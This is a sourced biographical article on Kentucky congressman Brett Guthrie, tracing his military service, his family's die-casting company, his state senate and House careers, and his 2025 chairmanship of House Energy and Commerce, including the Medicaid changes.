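# Brett Guthrie: from West Point and Kentucky industry to chair of House Energy and Commerce

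## West Point, the Army, Yale and Trace Die Cast: what biographies and company records show

Brett Guthrie (born 18 February 1964) is a Republican politician from Bowling Green, Kentucky. He has represented the state's 2nd congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2009 and has chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee since January 2025. Before entering politics, he was an Army artillery officer and then a manager at Trace Die Cast, his family's company, which makes aluminium car parts.

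House committees examine and rewrite most bills before the full House votes on them. *Biography*, from Congressman Brett Guthrie's office, describes Energy and Commerce as the oldest standing legislative committee in the House, with authority over energy, the environment, health care, telecommunications and consumer product safety. Much federal legislation on artificial intelligence must also go through the committee. A committee's chair belongs to the majority party, leads the committee and largely decides which bills get hearings and votes. The ranking member is the minority party's senior member on the committee and doesn't have that control over the agenda.

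Guthrie has been both ranking member and chair of the health subcommittee. *Meet Brett*, from his campaign, still describes him as the subcommittee's "top Republican", which refers to his time as ranking member, when Democrats held the House. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles candidates' records, lists him as chair from 2023, when Republicans had the majority again.

Most of the dates in this outline come from Vote Smart and from *Guthrie, Brett*, in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress.

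| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Graduates from the US Military Academy at West Point |
| 1987–1990 | Field artillery officer, 101st Airborne Division, Fort Campbell |
| 1990–2002 | Army Reserve |
| After active duty (year unknown) | Joins Trace Die Cast, later its vice president |
| 1997 | Master's in public and private management, Yale |
| 1999–2008 | Kentucky Senate, after winning election in 1998 |
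| From January 2009 | US House of Representatives |
| From January 2025 | Chair, Energy and Commerce Committee |

### The Army and Yale

West Point trains Army officers and awards them a bachelor's degree. Guthrie's was in economics, according to Vote Smart and *Rep. Brett Guthrie*, a profile on POPVOX, a site about lawmakers and legislation. He then went to the 101st Airborne at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. The 101st is an "air assault" division, which moves its infantry and artillery by helicopter.

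Field artillery is the Army branch that fires howitzers and rockets at targets miles away, usually out of the gun crews' sight. A young artillery officer might travel with an infantry company and radio back target locations. Another might command the guns or run the fire direction centre, where soldiers turn each location into a bearing, a barrel angle and a propellant charge. Guthrie's published biographies don't specify which of these jobs he did or mention any deployment, award or evaluation, so they can't be used to judge how good an officer he was.

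Biographies differ on when Guthrie's military service ended. *Meet Brett* says he was "honorably discharged from the military after the end of the Cold War", and neither it nor his office's biography mentions the Reserve. The Biographical Directory and Vote Smart both list him in the Army Reserve from 1990 to 2002, which would mean he was still a reservist during his first years in the Kentucky Senate. Most likely, only his active duty ended in 1990. Some online profiles call him a captain but date his service only from 1987 to 1990. Officers at that time usually needed about four years to reach captain, so if the rank is right, he was probably promoted in the Reserve.

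His role in the Reserve is unknown. Some reservists train with a unit one weekend a month and for a couple of weeks each year, while others have no regular duties but remain available for recall. His twelve years could have involved either arrangement or both. The Library of Congress holds a Brett Guthrie collection in its Veterans History Project, an archive of veterans' recollections, but the Library says in its *Disclaimer on Veterans History Project Collection Materials* that it does not verify participants' accounts and that they are no substitute for an official record of service.

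Guthrie earned a Master's in Public and Private Management (M.P.P.M.) from Yale in 1997. Some profiles call it an MBA, which is the wrong title but a fairly accurate description, since Yale's management school taught accounting, finance, economics, operations and other standard business subjects to students headed for companies, government and charities. The school replaced the M.P.P.M. with an MBA a couple of years after Guthrie graduated. The mixture suited someone who entered the state senate in 1999, though his biographies do not explain why he chose it.

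These five websites agree on the main points, but they are not independent and are closer to one source than to five. POPVOX's profile dates from the 2017–2018 Congress, and its sentences on the Army, Yale and Trace are nearly identical to those on the site of Guthrie's office today. Vote Smart and the Biographical Directory add dates, which may also come from information Guthrie supplied. There is no particular reason to doubt the outline, but the company's own records are more useful for his business career.

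### Trace Die Cast and its trade

Guthrie's father, Lowell Guthrie, started Trace in Bowling Green. Most accounts date the founding to 1988, but the company's *Annual Report* (2025) to the Kentucky Secretary of State gives a formation date of 20 October 1987. Presumably the company registered that autumn and began work the following year. *Trace Die Cast*, a customer profile from about 2023 by Bühler, the Swiss firm that supplies its machines, adds that Lowell Guthrie began with two die-casting machines and two partners, whom the congressman's biographies do not mention.

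Casting in general means pouring molten metal into a mould, which may consist of moist sand, metal or ceramic, as AMO (2022), the Advanced Manufacturing Office of the US Energy Department, explains. Die casting is the variety that forces the metal under pressure into a reusable steel mould, called a die. With aluminium the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. A furnace melts the aluminium. Trace uses recycled blocks. Bühler puts the temperature at 3,000°F, but aluminium melts at about 1,220°F and die casters work not far above that, so the figure can hardly refer to the metal itself.
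2. The machine closes the two halves of the die and clamps them together, since the incoming metal would otherwise push them apart. Bühler gives the clamping force of Trace's machines as 10,400 to 22,000 kilonewtons, or about 1,170 to 2,470 US tons.
3. A ladle tips a measured dose of metal into a cylinder, and a piston drives it into the die within a fraction of a second.
4. The piston keeps up the pressure while the metal cools and hardens.
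5. The die opens, pins push out the part, and sprays cool and coat the steel for the next shot.
6. Workers or presses trim off the surplus metal. Some parts then go on to drilling, milling and assembly.

Speed and pressure let the metal fill thin, complicated shapes before it sets. The steel die is expensive, so the method pays only when a customer wants many identical parts, and design mistakes cost a lot to fix. Schwarz's *Growth Engine*, an undated trade-magazine profile from around 2000, describes how Trace simulated the flow of metal on a computer before anyone built the die.

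At that time Trace mostly made transmission housings, along with engine brackets and parts for fuel systems, lawn equipment and gas meters. Schwarz names General Motors Powertrain, BorgWarner, Linamar and Tecumseh as customers. By about 2023, according to Bühler, Ford accounted for around 70% of Trace's output, and other customers included General Motors and Rivian. Chris Guthrie, the congressman's brother and Trace's president, told Bühler that the plant had made parts only for combustion-engine vehicles in 2018, but that 40% of its output now went into electric cars. One of the main products was the tray that holds and protects the battery. He expected an even split by 2024, but that forecast appeared in a supplier's marketing material at a time when electric-car sales looked especially promising.

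In the undated trade article *How One Company Turned the Skilled Labor Shortage Into an Opportunity*, Boucher calls Trace one of the largest die casters in North America. Trace's report on its staff 401(k) retirement plan, filed on the Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025), also helps show the company's size.

| Date | Die-casting machines | Workforce | Source |
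|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2 | 10 | Bühler (machines), Schwarz (workforce) |
| 1997 | – | 170 | Schwarz |
| About 2000 | 24 | 260 | Schwarz |
| About 2023 | 41 | Around 400 | Bühler |
| End of 2024 | – | 369 active plan participants | Department of Labor |
| Undated | 44 | – | Boucher |

The 369 "active participants" include employees who could join the plan but have saved nothing in it (only 157 people had a balance) and exclude anyone not yet eligible, so the figure only approximates the company's headcount. But it is the one recent figure that the company had to give under penalty of law, and it is consistent with Bühler's round number.

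### Guthrie's job, board seat and stake

Vote Smart and *Meet Brett* both list Guthrie as vice president at Trace. His office's biography says only that he "joined" the company. None of the three gives dates for the job or names a department.

The only outside account of Guthrie's role is a teaching case for business students at Stanford. *Trace Die Cast* (Grousbeck, 2002) describes the brothers Kent, Chris and Brett as having taken on more responsibility over the previous five years, until they managed daily operations. That period would have begun around 1997, the year of Brett's Yale degree, but the case's published summary does not distinguish between the brothers' paths, so it does not show whether he returned from Yale to a bigger job. From January 1999 he was also a state senator, and how he divided his time is unknown.

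This makes it hard to credit or blame him for the company's results. Schwarz reports, using the company's figure, that Trace's sales grew by an average of 20% a year over its first ten years, but Lowell Guthrie had started the firm and others helped to run it. The manager Schwarz interviewed was Rod England, the director of finance, sales and administration, and the article does not mention Brett Guthrie. Vote Smart lists Brett Guthrie as a member of the American Society for Quality, which fits a career in manufacturing but is only weak evidence of what he worked on.

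There is no clear date for his departure either, and he has kept a seat on the board. *Congressman Sits on Board of Family Business* (Kotch, 2019), an article for the investigative site Sludge, examined the financial disclosure that Guthrie filed with the House for 2017. In the disclosure, Guthrie described himself as on a "leave of absence for government service" and reported an unpaid seat on Trace's board. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2023) lists him as a director, and so does the 2025 edition, which the company filed a month after he became committee chair. In both years Chris Guthrie was president and Brett Guthrie held no other office. "Former vice president" is therefore accurate, but he still has a connection with the company.

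House members report their assets in broad bands, not exact sums. Kotch found these holdings in Trace for 2017:

- $1 million to $5 million through the Lowell Guthrie Irrevocable Trust, jointly with his wife
- $1 million to $5 million through the Brett Guthrie Gift Trust
- $250,001 to $500,000 in shares held directly, which paid $5,001 to $15,000 in dividends that year

Together they come to between $2.25 million and $10.5 million. Kotch's "as much as $10.5 million" is the top of that range. Guthrie also reported $50,001 to $100,000 in deferred compensation and two more trusts whose contents he did not specify. Disclosed Capitol's *Brett Guthrie (R-KY) Stock Trades & Portfolio*, which draws on House filings, shows one purchase of Trace stock, worth $1,000 to $15,000, in February 2015. None of this shows what percentage of the company he owns, and the value may have changed a good deal since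 2017.

Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Kotch that Guthrie's holding in Trace was a "clear conflict of interest", because Guthrie sat on a committee with authority over commerce and vehicle safety. Holman wanted him to stay out of legislation that directly affected his own finances. Guthrie's office did not answer Kotch's request for comment. House rules allow both the holding and his board seat. They bar members from the boards of publicly traded companies, but Trace is private and does not pay him for the seat. Sludge's *Congress Newcomers Hold Millions in Stocks Tied to Their Committees* (2025) reports that the House Ethics Manual does not require members to sell what they own on taking office, because most bills affect a whole class of shareholders and not one member alone.

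Kotch's main example is tariffs. In 2018 Guthrie said he was worried about President Trump's tariffs and would support requiring Congress to approve new ones, with exceptions for China and national security. A company that buys aluminium would probably have liked that, but so would many other manufacturers, and the overlap does not show that Trace was his reason. His later record on cars also complicates the suspicion. Trace had invested heavily in parts for electric vehicles, yet as chair Guthrie has opposed electric-vehicle mandates, for instance in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Issues Subpoena to California Air Resources Board*.

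### Public money and the pandemic loan

In *Meet Brett*, the campaign presents his time at Trace as a lesson in how government can help small firms and how often it harms them instead. In 2003, while Guthrie was a state senator, a Kentucky development agency approved a $4.28 million tax credit for Trace, which Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* ties to a $5.85 million investment and an estimated 106 new jobs. The company may not have claimed the full amount. From 2010 to 2012, when Guthrie was in Congress, Trace received three loans through the federal Small Business Administration, totaling close to $5.6 million by Kotch's count. Neither Good Jobs First nor Kotch offers evidence that Guthrie influenced these decisions.

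The government help that caused a public argument came during the pandemic, through the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). Congress created the program in March 2020, as part of the CARES Act, to lend businesses money to keep paying their staff. The government would forgive a loan if the business spent it on payroll and other permitted costs. Guthrie spoke in favour of the act on 27 March 2020, the day the House passed it by voice vote.

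Trace Die Cast borrowed $4.3 million through the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), and the government later forgave the loan. *Businesses associated with these GOP politicians had pandemic loan program borrowings forgiven* (Nguyen, 2022), a PolitiFact fact-check, makes clear that the borrower was the company, not Guthrie. By November 2022 the government had forgiven all or part of 10.5 million of the 11.5 million PPP loans, according to *One reason why a Paycheck Protection Program loan may not have been forgiven* (2022), on the federal pandemic oversight website. Trace's loan was about a hundred times the $42,000 average, but the average borrower did not have hundreds of employees. Most businesses could borrow two and a half times their monthly payroll, so $4.3 million implies a payroll of about $20 million a year. That is some $50,000 per person for a workforce of 400, which is plausible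 for a factory like this one.

In August 2022 Guthrie criticised President Biden's plan to cancel up to $10,000 of student debt for eligible borrowers. House Republicans on the Judiciary Committee had posted that people who take out a loan should pay it back. The Center for American Progress Action, a left-leaning policy group, replied with a list of 13 Republican members of Congress, including Guthrie, and their forgiven PPP loans. The White House made the same charge of hypocrisy against other Republicans. Nguyen compared the list with a ProPublica database of federal loan records and rated it true, though it gave the wrong amounts for two members other than Guthrie.

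Nguyen also noted that the two kinds of relief were not entirely parallel. Congress designed PPP loans to be forgiven on stated conditions, while students had borrowed on the understanding that they would repay. This difference is a fair answer to the crudest form of the charge, but it does not resolve the complaint that Guthrie objected to public relief for other borrowers after a company he partly owned had received millions. As a shareholder, he presumably gained something from the forgiven loan, though nobody can calculate how much without knowing the size of his stake.

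Nguyen's article contains no response from Guthrie, but another member on the list, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, defended the loans in it, arguing that they kept people in work while the government shut down much of the economy. The Kentucky Democratic Party revived the charge when House Republicans chose Guthrie to lead Energy and Commerce. In *House Republicans Tap Out-of-Touch Brett Guthrie as Energy & Commerce Committee Chair* (2024), it said that he had "stayed silent" when "his" PPP loans "were forgiven by Kentucky taxpayers". Trace received the only loan, and federal taxpayers bore the cost of forgiving it.

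## The Kentucky Senate and the House before 2025: what election returns and bills show

Guthrie was still working for his family's car-parts company when he ran for the Kentucky Senate in 1998, in the 32nd district around Bowling Green. He won this first election by 130 votes, beating the Democrat Ron Murphy 13,493 to 13,363.

Guthrie's win over Murphy helped Republicans gain a majority in the state senate. Democrats held 20 of the 38 seats after that election, but in 1999 two of their senators switched parties, which gave Republicans control of the chamber for the first time. Had Murphy won, the same two switches would have produced a 19–19 tie. Guthrie spent most of his time there in the majority, which allowed him to chair a committee.

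No Democrat ran against Guthrie in 2002 or 2006, when he received 19,498 and 21,695 votes. A Democrat, Nicholas Kafoglis, had held the seat before him, and another, Mike Reynolds, won it after he left, so Guthrie's own standing probably had something to do with the lack of opponents. The returns can't show how much, since they don't record who considered running and decided against it.

### Work in the state senate

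Guthrie chaired the Transportation Committee, which handles bills on roads, vehicles and driving licences, and was vice chair of Economic Development, Tourism and Labor. Both posts suited a manager from a car-parts company, though it is unclear whether he asked for either. Trace's 2003 state tax credit was close to the second committee's subject, but the committee did not award it.

In February 2008 Guthrie introduced a bill on surgical assistants, who help surgeons during operations. According to the Kentucky General Assembly's *SB137* (2008), the original version would have changed the definition of a certified surgical assistant, widened the list of organisations that could certify one, dropped a work-experience requirement and added a seat to the state's advisory committee on the profession. It would also have created a temporary certificate. A Senate committee cut everything except the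 temporary certificate, and the Senate passed the rest by 38 votes to 0 on 4 March. The bill then went to the House Health and Welfare Committee, which listed it for consideration on 21 March, but it got no further.

The unanimous vote is little evidence of Guthrie's powers of persuasion. The bill was on the consent calendar, which the Senate uses for measures that nobody is expected to oppose, and the committee had already removed most of what might have drawn objections. The bill's failure is also little evidence about him, since Democrats controlled the state House and many minor bills run out of time there.

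Guthrie proposed an even smaller amendment the previous year, to replace one legal cross-reference in House Bill 89 with another, according to a form from the Kentucky General Assembly (2007). The reference he wanted to remove was to a section of the state's traffic law, which fits his work on transportation. The spaces on the form for whether the Senate adopted the amendment are blank.

Two documents from the last two of his ten years in the state senate are too few to calculate a success rate. Counting the bills he sponsored would also leave out much of what a chair does, such as giving a colleague's bill a hearing or leaving it off the agenda.

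### How he reached Congress

Ron Lewis, a Republican, had represented Kentucky's 2nd congressional district since 1994. Roll Call's *Lewis Files for Re-election Debunking Rumors* (2007) reported that he had filed for re-election, which seemed to settle rumours in late 2007 that he would retire. On 29 January 2008, just before the 4 p.m. filing deadline, Lewis withdrew, and his chief of staff, Daniel London, filed for the seat at about the same time.

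London admitted that evening that they had chosen the hour to try to avoid a Republican primary. But the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's campaign organisation for House races, had suspected that Lewis might leave and had recruited Guthrie, according to Roll Call's *Lewis and Hulshof Join House GOP Exodus* (2008). Guthrie filed his own papers before the deadline.

Accounts of the afternoon differ. CBS News' *GOP Rep. Ron Lewis Not Running For Reelection* reports, citing the head of the state elections board, that London went to the secretary of state's office himself. The Center for Politics' *House Outlook for 2008*, a set of forecasts from the University of Virginia, says that London's wife filed the papers in secret and that someone had tipped Guthrie off. The elections official was in a better position to know who came to the office.

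London withdrew on 7 February, more than three months before the primary, and offered Guthrie his "absolute full support", as Roll Call's *Lewis Aide Ends House Bid That Party Establishment Fought* (2008) reported. Lewis apologised the same day for his "poor judgment". By then much of the state's Republican establishment, including US senators Mitch McConnell and Jim Bunning, was lining up behind Guthrie. London denied that anyone had pressured him to leave and gave family reasons, while an unnamed Kentucky insider told Roll Call that London had been "hopelessly outgunned". Some profiles of Guthrie wrongly say that he defeated London for the nomination.

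Guthrie was therefore unopposed for the Republican nomination. Lewis had tried to pick his successor, but other party leaders chose Guthrie instead. Guthrie also risked little by running, because his four-year state Senate term lasted until the end of 2010.

The general election was harder. President Bush had carried the district by more than 30 points in 2004, but Lewis had won only 55% in 2006 after spending almost $2 million. In November 2007 the Democrat Steve Beshear took 56% there when he was elected governor. The Center for Politics rated Guthrie's race a toss-up. His opponent was David Boswell, a colleague in the state senate and a former state agriculture commissioner. Boswell opposed abortion rights and favoured gun rights, so it was hard to portray him as a liberal.

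Guthrie won by 158,936 votes to 143,379. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, won about 60% of the district's vote on the same day, so many of McCain's voters must have voted for Boswell or skipped the House race.

He has not had a close general election since:

| Year | Guthrie | Democratic opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 52.6% | David Boswell, 47.4% |
| 2010 | 67.9% | Ed Marksberry, 32.1% |
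| 2012 | 64.3% | David Lynn Williams, 31.7% |
| 2014 | 69.2% | Ron Leach, 30.8% |
| 2016 | 100% | None |
| 2018 | 66.7% | Hank Linderman, 31.1% |
| 2020 | 71.0% | Hank Linderman, 26.3% |
| 2022 | 71.9% | Hank Linderman, 28.1% |
| 2024 | 73.1% | Hank Linderman, 26.9% |

Guthrie's vote share jumped between 2008 and 2010, but 2010 was both a national Republican wave and his first race as an incumbent, and it's impossible to tell from the returns how much each contributed. Kentucky also redrew its districts before the 2012 and 2022 elections, so the later percentages come from a somewhat different set of voters. Still, the seat is clearly safe, and in 2024 Guthrie's share of the vote in the district was about three points higher than Donald Trump's.

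A member with a safe seat can spend time on committee work and raise money that the campaign may not need. Guthrie had more than $2 million in his campaign account when he filed for the 2018 election, according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky Rep. Brett Guthrie Is Running For Re-Election* (2017), although he had faced no opponent the year before. Members can give such money to colleagues and the party, which helps anyone who hopes to lead a committee.

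### Committees in the House

Guthrie started in 2009 on the education and transportation committees, which was similar to his work in Kentucky. He joined Energy and Commerce in 2011, after Republicans won the House. He later served on the Education and the Workforce Committee as well, and chaired its subcommittee on higher education in 2017 and 2018.

Health care became his main subject at Energy and Commerce. In 2015 the committee's Republican leaders put him in charge of a task force on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. He was the senior Republican on the oversight subcommittee from 2019 to 2021, then on the health subcommittee, which he began chairing in 2023. The health subcommittee is the first to consider most bills on Medicaid, drug approval and public health, and many on Medicare, the program for older and disabled people.

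He usually voted with his party's leaders, even when that was unpopular among other Republicans. In October 2013, he voted for the deal that ended a 16-day government shutdown, though most House Republicans voted against it. He also supported repealing and replacing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and voted for the 2017 tax cuts.

### Missing children and student loans

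Guthrie sponsored the Missing Children's Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2013, which renewed federal support through the 2018 budget year for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center is a nonprofit that helps find missing children and takes reports of sexual exploitation, including from internet companies. The bill authorised up to $40 million a year, which Congress still had to provide in its annual spending bills. The House passed it 407 to 2 within a week of its introduction, the Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and President Obama signed it that month.

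Guthrie sponsored this law, but it was not much of a test of his skill as a legislator. The centre already existed and had support from both parties, and its authorisation was about to expire, so somebody on the education committee was going to sponsor the renewal. His sponsorship shows that the committee's leaders trusted him with the bill and that he could get routine legislation through on time.

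The PROSPER Act, from December 2017, was far more ambitious and failed. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, who chaired the education committee, was the sponsor, and Guthrie introduced it with her as chair of the higher education subcommittee. The bill would have rewritten the main federal law on colleges and student aid:

- New borrowers could no longer have used Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining federal student debt of teachers, nurses, soldiers and other public-service workers after ten years of payments.
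- One loan program would have replaced several, with new limits on how much graduate students and parents could borrow.
- Students could have used federal grants for shorter, job-focused courses.
- For-profit colleges would no longer have had to get at least 10% of their revenue from sources other than federal student aid.

Critics mainly objected that the bill would make college more expensive for the people who needed help most. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected it to cut federal spending by nearly $15 billion over ten years. Critics also warned that hospitals, schools and rural legal offices would find it harder to recruit graduates with large debts, and that looser rules would help for-profit colleges with poor results.

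Guthrie and Foxx argued that the existing system was too complicated and left too many students with debt but without the skills employers wanted. Supporters also believed that open-ended forgiveness encouraged graduate students to borrow more and universities to charge more. The limits on graduate borrowing addressed that problem. It is less clear how ending the 10% rule would have protected students, since the rule was meant to make for-profit colleges show that someone other than the federal government would pay for their courses.

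The committee approved the bill on a party-line vote of 23 to 17, but Republican leaders never brought it to the House floor, despite their majority. Guthrie's position was consistent, as he was trying to limit loan forgiveness nearly five years before he criticised President Biden's plan to cancel student debt.

### Opioids

Drug overdoses killed about 70,000 Americans in 2017, and Kentucky had one of the highest death rates. The next year Congress passed the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, which combined dozens of smaller bills. It allowed Medicare to pay for methadone treatment at specialised clinics, let more nurses prescribe buprenorphine, another medicine for opioid addiction, and temporarily gave states more freedom to spend Medicaid money on inpatient treatment. It also required better tracking of packages from abroad, because dealers were ordering fentanyl by post.

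Greg Walden of Oregon, then chair of Energy and Commerce, sponsored the package. Guthrie's main contribution was a bill he had written with Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, to fund centres that offer medication, counselling and help finding work in one place. It became a section of the larger law, which passed the House by 393 votes to 8 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Some public health experts complained that the law provided too little money, for too short a time, for an epidemic of that size.

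The recovery-centre bill also shows why legislators' success rates mislead. It never became law under its own number, so a count of enacted bills would list it as a failure, although its contents are in force. The same count would give Guthrie full credit for the missing children act, which probably would have passed with any sponsor.

Guthrie had a larger role in renewing the law. Many of its programs were due to expire in September 2023, and Guthrie, by then chair of the health subcommittee, sponsored a bill to extend them. The House passed it that December by 386 votes to 37, but the Senate did not take it up. A year later congressional leaders put a version into a broad spending deal, which collapsed when Trump and Elon Musk opposed it. Guthrie introduced the bill again in 2025, and the House passed it by 366 votes to 57. Trump signed it on 1 December 2025.

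The bill had become more controversial by then, mostly because of events outside it. Democratic opponents said that renewing the programs meant little while the administration was cutting staff at the agency that ran them and Republicans were trying to reduce spending on Medicaid, which pays for a large share of addiction treatment. Guthrie answered that the programs worked and communities needed them to continue. Both arguments could be right, since authorising a program doesn't guarantee the staff or money to run it.

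### Medicare drug prices

In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs that have no generic competition. A negotiated price can take effect about nine years after approval for small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, and about thirteen years after approval for biologics, which are made in living cells and usually injected.

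In early 2024, Guthrie joined two North Carolina representatives, Republican Greg Murphy and Democrat Don Davis, on a bill that would have given pills the same thirteen years as biologics. Supporters called the existing difference a "pill penalty". They argued that companies choose which drugs to develop partly by how long they can charge full price, so a shorter period for pills would push investment towards biologics, even where a pill would be cheaper to make and easier to take. The shorter period might also discourage companies from testing an approved pill against other diseases, because those trials often take years and leave less time to earn the money back.

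Opponents replied that the bill would keep prices high for four more years on some of the drugs Medicare patients use most. They also doubted that negotiation would harm research much. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the 2022 law would prevent about 13 of roughly 1,300 new drugs over thirty years.

That estimate weakens the broad claim that negotiation will sharply reduce research, but it does not settle the narrower argument about pills, because companies could move money from pills to biologics without much change in the total number of drugs. Guthrie and the other supporters chose the solution that drug companies preferred, although Congress could also have removed the imbalance by shortening the period for biologics, which would have saved Medicare money instead of costing it.

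Neither chamber voted on the bill before that Congress ended in January 2025. Drug companies have donated to Guthrie's campaigns, as they do to many members who write health laws, but bill records can't show whether the donations affected his position or whether the companies donated because he already held it. The records also leave out most of the private bargaining over what a subcommittee takes up.

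### Technology before 2025

Guthrie had some experience with technology policy, mainly in telecommunications. He and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led a group of House members interested in radio spectrum, the frequencies that phones and other wireless devices share. They were also two of the four original backers of the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020. It barred telecom companies from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment the government considered a security threat, and set up a program to help smaller companies replace what they had already bought. Its main targets were the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. In July 2013, Guthrie joined the narrow majority that defeated an attempt to end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

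None of his major bills from these years dealt with artificial intelligence. His health subcommittee held a hearing on AI in medicine in November 2023, but he was not on the 24-member AI task force that House leaders from both parties appointed the following February.

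## Chairing Energy and Commerce: what committee records and reporting show

Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington state, who had chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee since 2023, announced in February 2024 that she would retire from Congress. Guthrie, then chair of the health subcommittee, and Bob Latta of Ohio, who chaired the communications subcommittee, both wanted to succeed her. The House Republican Steering Committee, which recommends committee chairs, picked Guthrie on 9 December 2024. The full Republican conference still had to approve him, but this was a formality.

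### Why Guthrie beat Latta

Latta was the committee's most senior Republican and had served on all six of its subcommittees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Brett Guthrie to chair House Energy and Commerce Committee*. Some Steering Committee members cared about that experience. In the Washington Examiner's *Permitting for 'as much energy as possible' tops Bob Latta's agenda*, published before the vote, a senior Republican staffer called the race a "live ball" and said members who had thought Guthrie was ahead were changing their minds.

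Guthrie had wide support in the party. Buddy Carter of Georgia, a possible rival, decided to seek the health subcommittee chair instead and backed Guthrie, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carter to Seek House Health Gavel, Will Support Guthrie as Chair* (October 2024).

Guthrie had also given the party far more money than Latta. Loftus (2025), in *KY's Brett Guthrie holds plum chairmanship after raising big money*, described a study by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the pressure on members to raise funds for their parties. Guthrie's campaign gave $2.5 million to the National Republican Congressional Committee in 2023 and 2024, more than half of the campaign's total spending. Latta's campaign gave nearly $1.3 million. None of the other ten committee leaders in the study, from either party, gave more than $1.5 million.

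Both parties expect these "dues" from members who want powerful posts. Thomas Massie, another Kentucky Republican, refused to pay them and told Loftus that the system was "extortion". Michael Beckel of Issue One said more cautiously that Guthrie's fundraising "certainly didn't hurt him". The evidence supports little more than that. The amounts are reliable because they come from campaign finance filings, but Steering Committee members don't have to explain their votes, and a well-liked member with a safe seat might have won anyway.

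In *Guthrie Elected as Chair of the House Energy & Commerce Committee* (2024), a press release from his office, Guthrie promised to lower energy prices, protect children online, keep America ahead in technology and reduce health costs. Reporters had more detail on his plans:

- **Health:** his office told Axios (2024) that he wanted to scrutinise the Inflation Reduction Act and the companies that act as intermediaries in the drug supply.
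- **Technology:** Axios' *Rep. Brett Guthrie wins Energy and Commerce gavel* listed beating China to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and renewing the Federal Communications Commission's authority over radio spectrum.
- **Energy:** he planned to speed up permits and roll back climate rules, according to Portuondo (2024), in *Guthrie is set to lead E&C. What that means for energy, climate*.

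Guthrie's statement did not mention Medicaid, which soon became the hardest part of his job.

### The 2025 budget bill

Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise keep debate going indefinitely. Budget reconciliation is a way around this for bills about spending and taxes, which can pass by simple majority. Republicans had 53 senators in 2025, so they put much of President Trump's agenda into one reconciliation bill. The procedure works like this:

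1. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution, which tells committees how much to save or spend.
2. Each committee writes its part of the bill and approves it at a markup, a meeting where members propose amendments and vote on them.
3. The House Budget Committee puts the parts together, and the full House votes.
4. The Senate can change the bill. Any senator can object to a provision that has little to do with the budget, and it then takes 60 votes to keep it.
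5. Both chambers pass the same text and send it to the president.

The resolution required Energy and Commerce to save at least $880 billion over ten years, more than any other committee. Republicans wanted the money to help pay for extending the 2017 tax cuts, and they had ruled out cutting Medicare. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated that Medicaid made up 93% of the committee's spending outside Medicare. The rest came to less than $600 billion, so Guthrie could not have reached the target without large savings from Medicaid, though he had some control over where in the program those savings came from.

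The committee published its text on the evening of Sunday 11 May 2025 and began the markup that Tuesday. The markup ran through the night and lasted more than 26 hours. Police arrested protesters in the room, some in wheelchairs. Republicans voted down the Democrats' amendments on Medicaid, and the committee approved its part of the bill 30 to 24, along party lines.

Guthrie kept every Republican on his side, including several from competitive districts. But by then Republicans had dropped the ideas that worried those members most. One was a "per capita cap", a limit on federal Medicaid spending per enrollee. Guthrie had supported such a cap in the past.

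The committee's text also renewed the spectrum authority, took back unspent climate funds and included the AI moratorium, which the Senate removed. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The Senate passed its own version 51 to 50. The House accepted it by 218 to 214 on 3 July, with Guthrie voting in favour, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What changed in Medicaid

Most of the new rules for patients affect adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid. The expansion covers people with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line in states that opt in, and the federal government pays 90% of the cost. Kentucky joined in 2014. Almost a third of Kentuckians are on some form of Medicaid, according to Loftus.

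The law differs in several ways from the text that Guthrie's committee approved:

| Subject | Committee's text, May 2025 | Law, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work requirement for expansion adults | 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, from 2029; parents of dependent children exempt | Same hours, from January 2027; parents exempt only if they have a child of 13 or under |
| Eligibility checks for expansion adults | Every six months | Every six months |
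| Charges for expansion adults above the poverty line | Up to $35 for some services | Up to $35 for some services |
| State taxes on hospitals and other providers | No new or higher taxes | Also lowers the limit on most of these taxes in expansion states, from 6% of revenue to 3.5% by 2032 |
| Extra payments that states direct to hospitals | Limits new ones | Also reduces existing ones from 2028 |
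| States that cover unauthorised immigrants with their own money | Federal share for expansion adults falls to 80% | No such penalty |
| Rural health fund | None | $50 billion over five years |

States use the revenue from provider taxes to claim matching federal money, much of which goes back to the hospitals. The Senate restricted this arrangement more tightly than Guthrie's committee had. Guthrie did not write the Senate's change, but he voted for it.

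The CBO first estimated that the committee's health provisions would leave 8.6 million more people without insurance in 2034. It estimated 10 million for the final law, about 7.5 million of them because of the Medicaid changes. It expected the law to reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years. The work requirement accounted for $326 billion of the savings and 5.3 million of the newly uninsured.

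During the markup, Democrats often used a higher figure, 13.7 million, which included people expected to lose coverage because of a proposed regulation and the end of temporary insurance subsidies. The bill did not extend those subsidies, but they were already set to expire under existing law, so 8.6 million was the fairer estimate for the bill before the committee.

### The argument over Medicaid

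Guthrie argued that Medicaid had grown well beyond the people who most needed it, such as children, pregnant women and disabled people. He thought adults who could work should do so in return for coverage, and states should stop paying for people who didn't qualify. He presented the savings as a way to protect the program for everyone else. Republicans also pointed out that Medicaid spending would still grow, but more slowly than under the old law.

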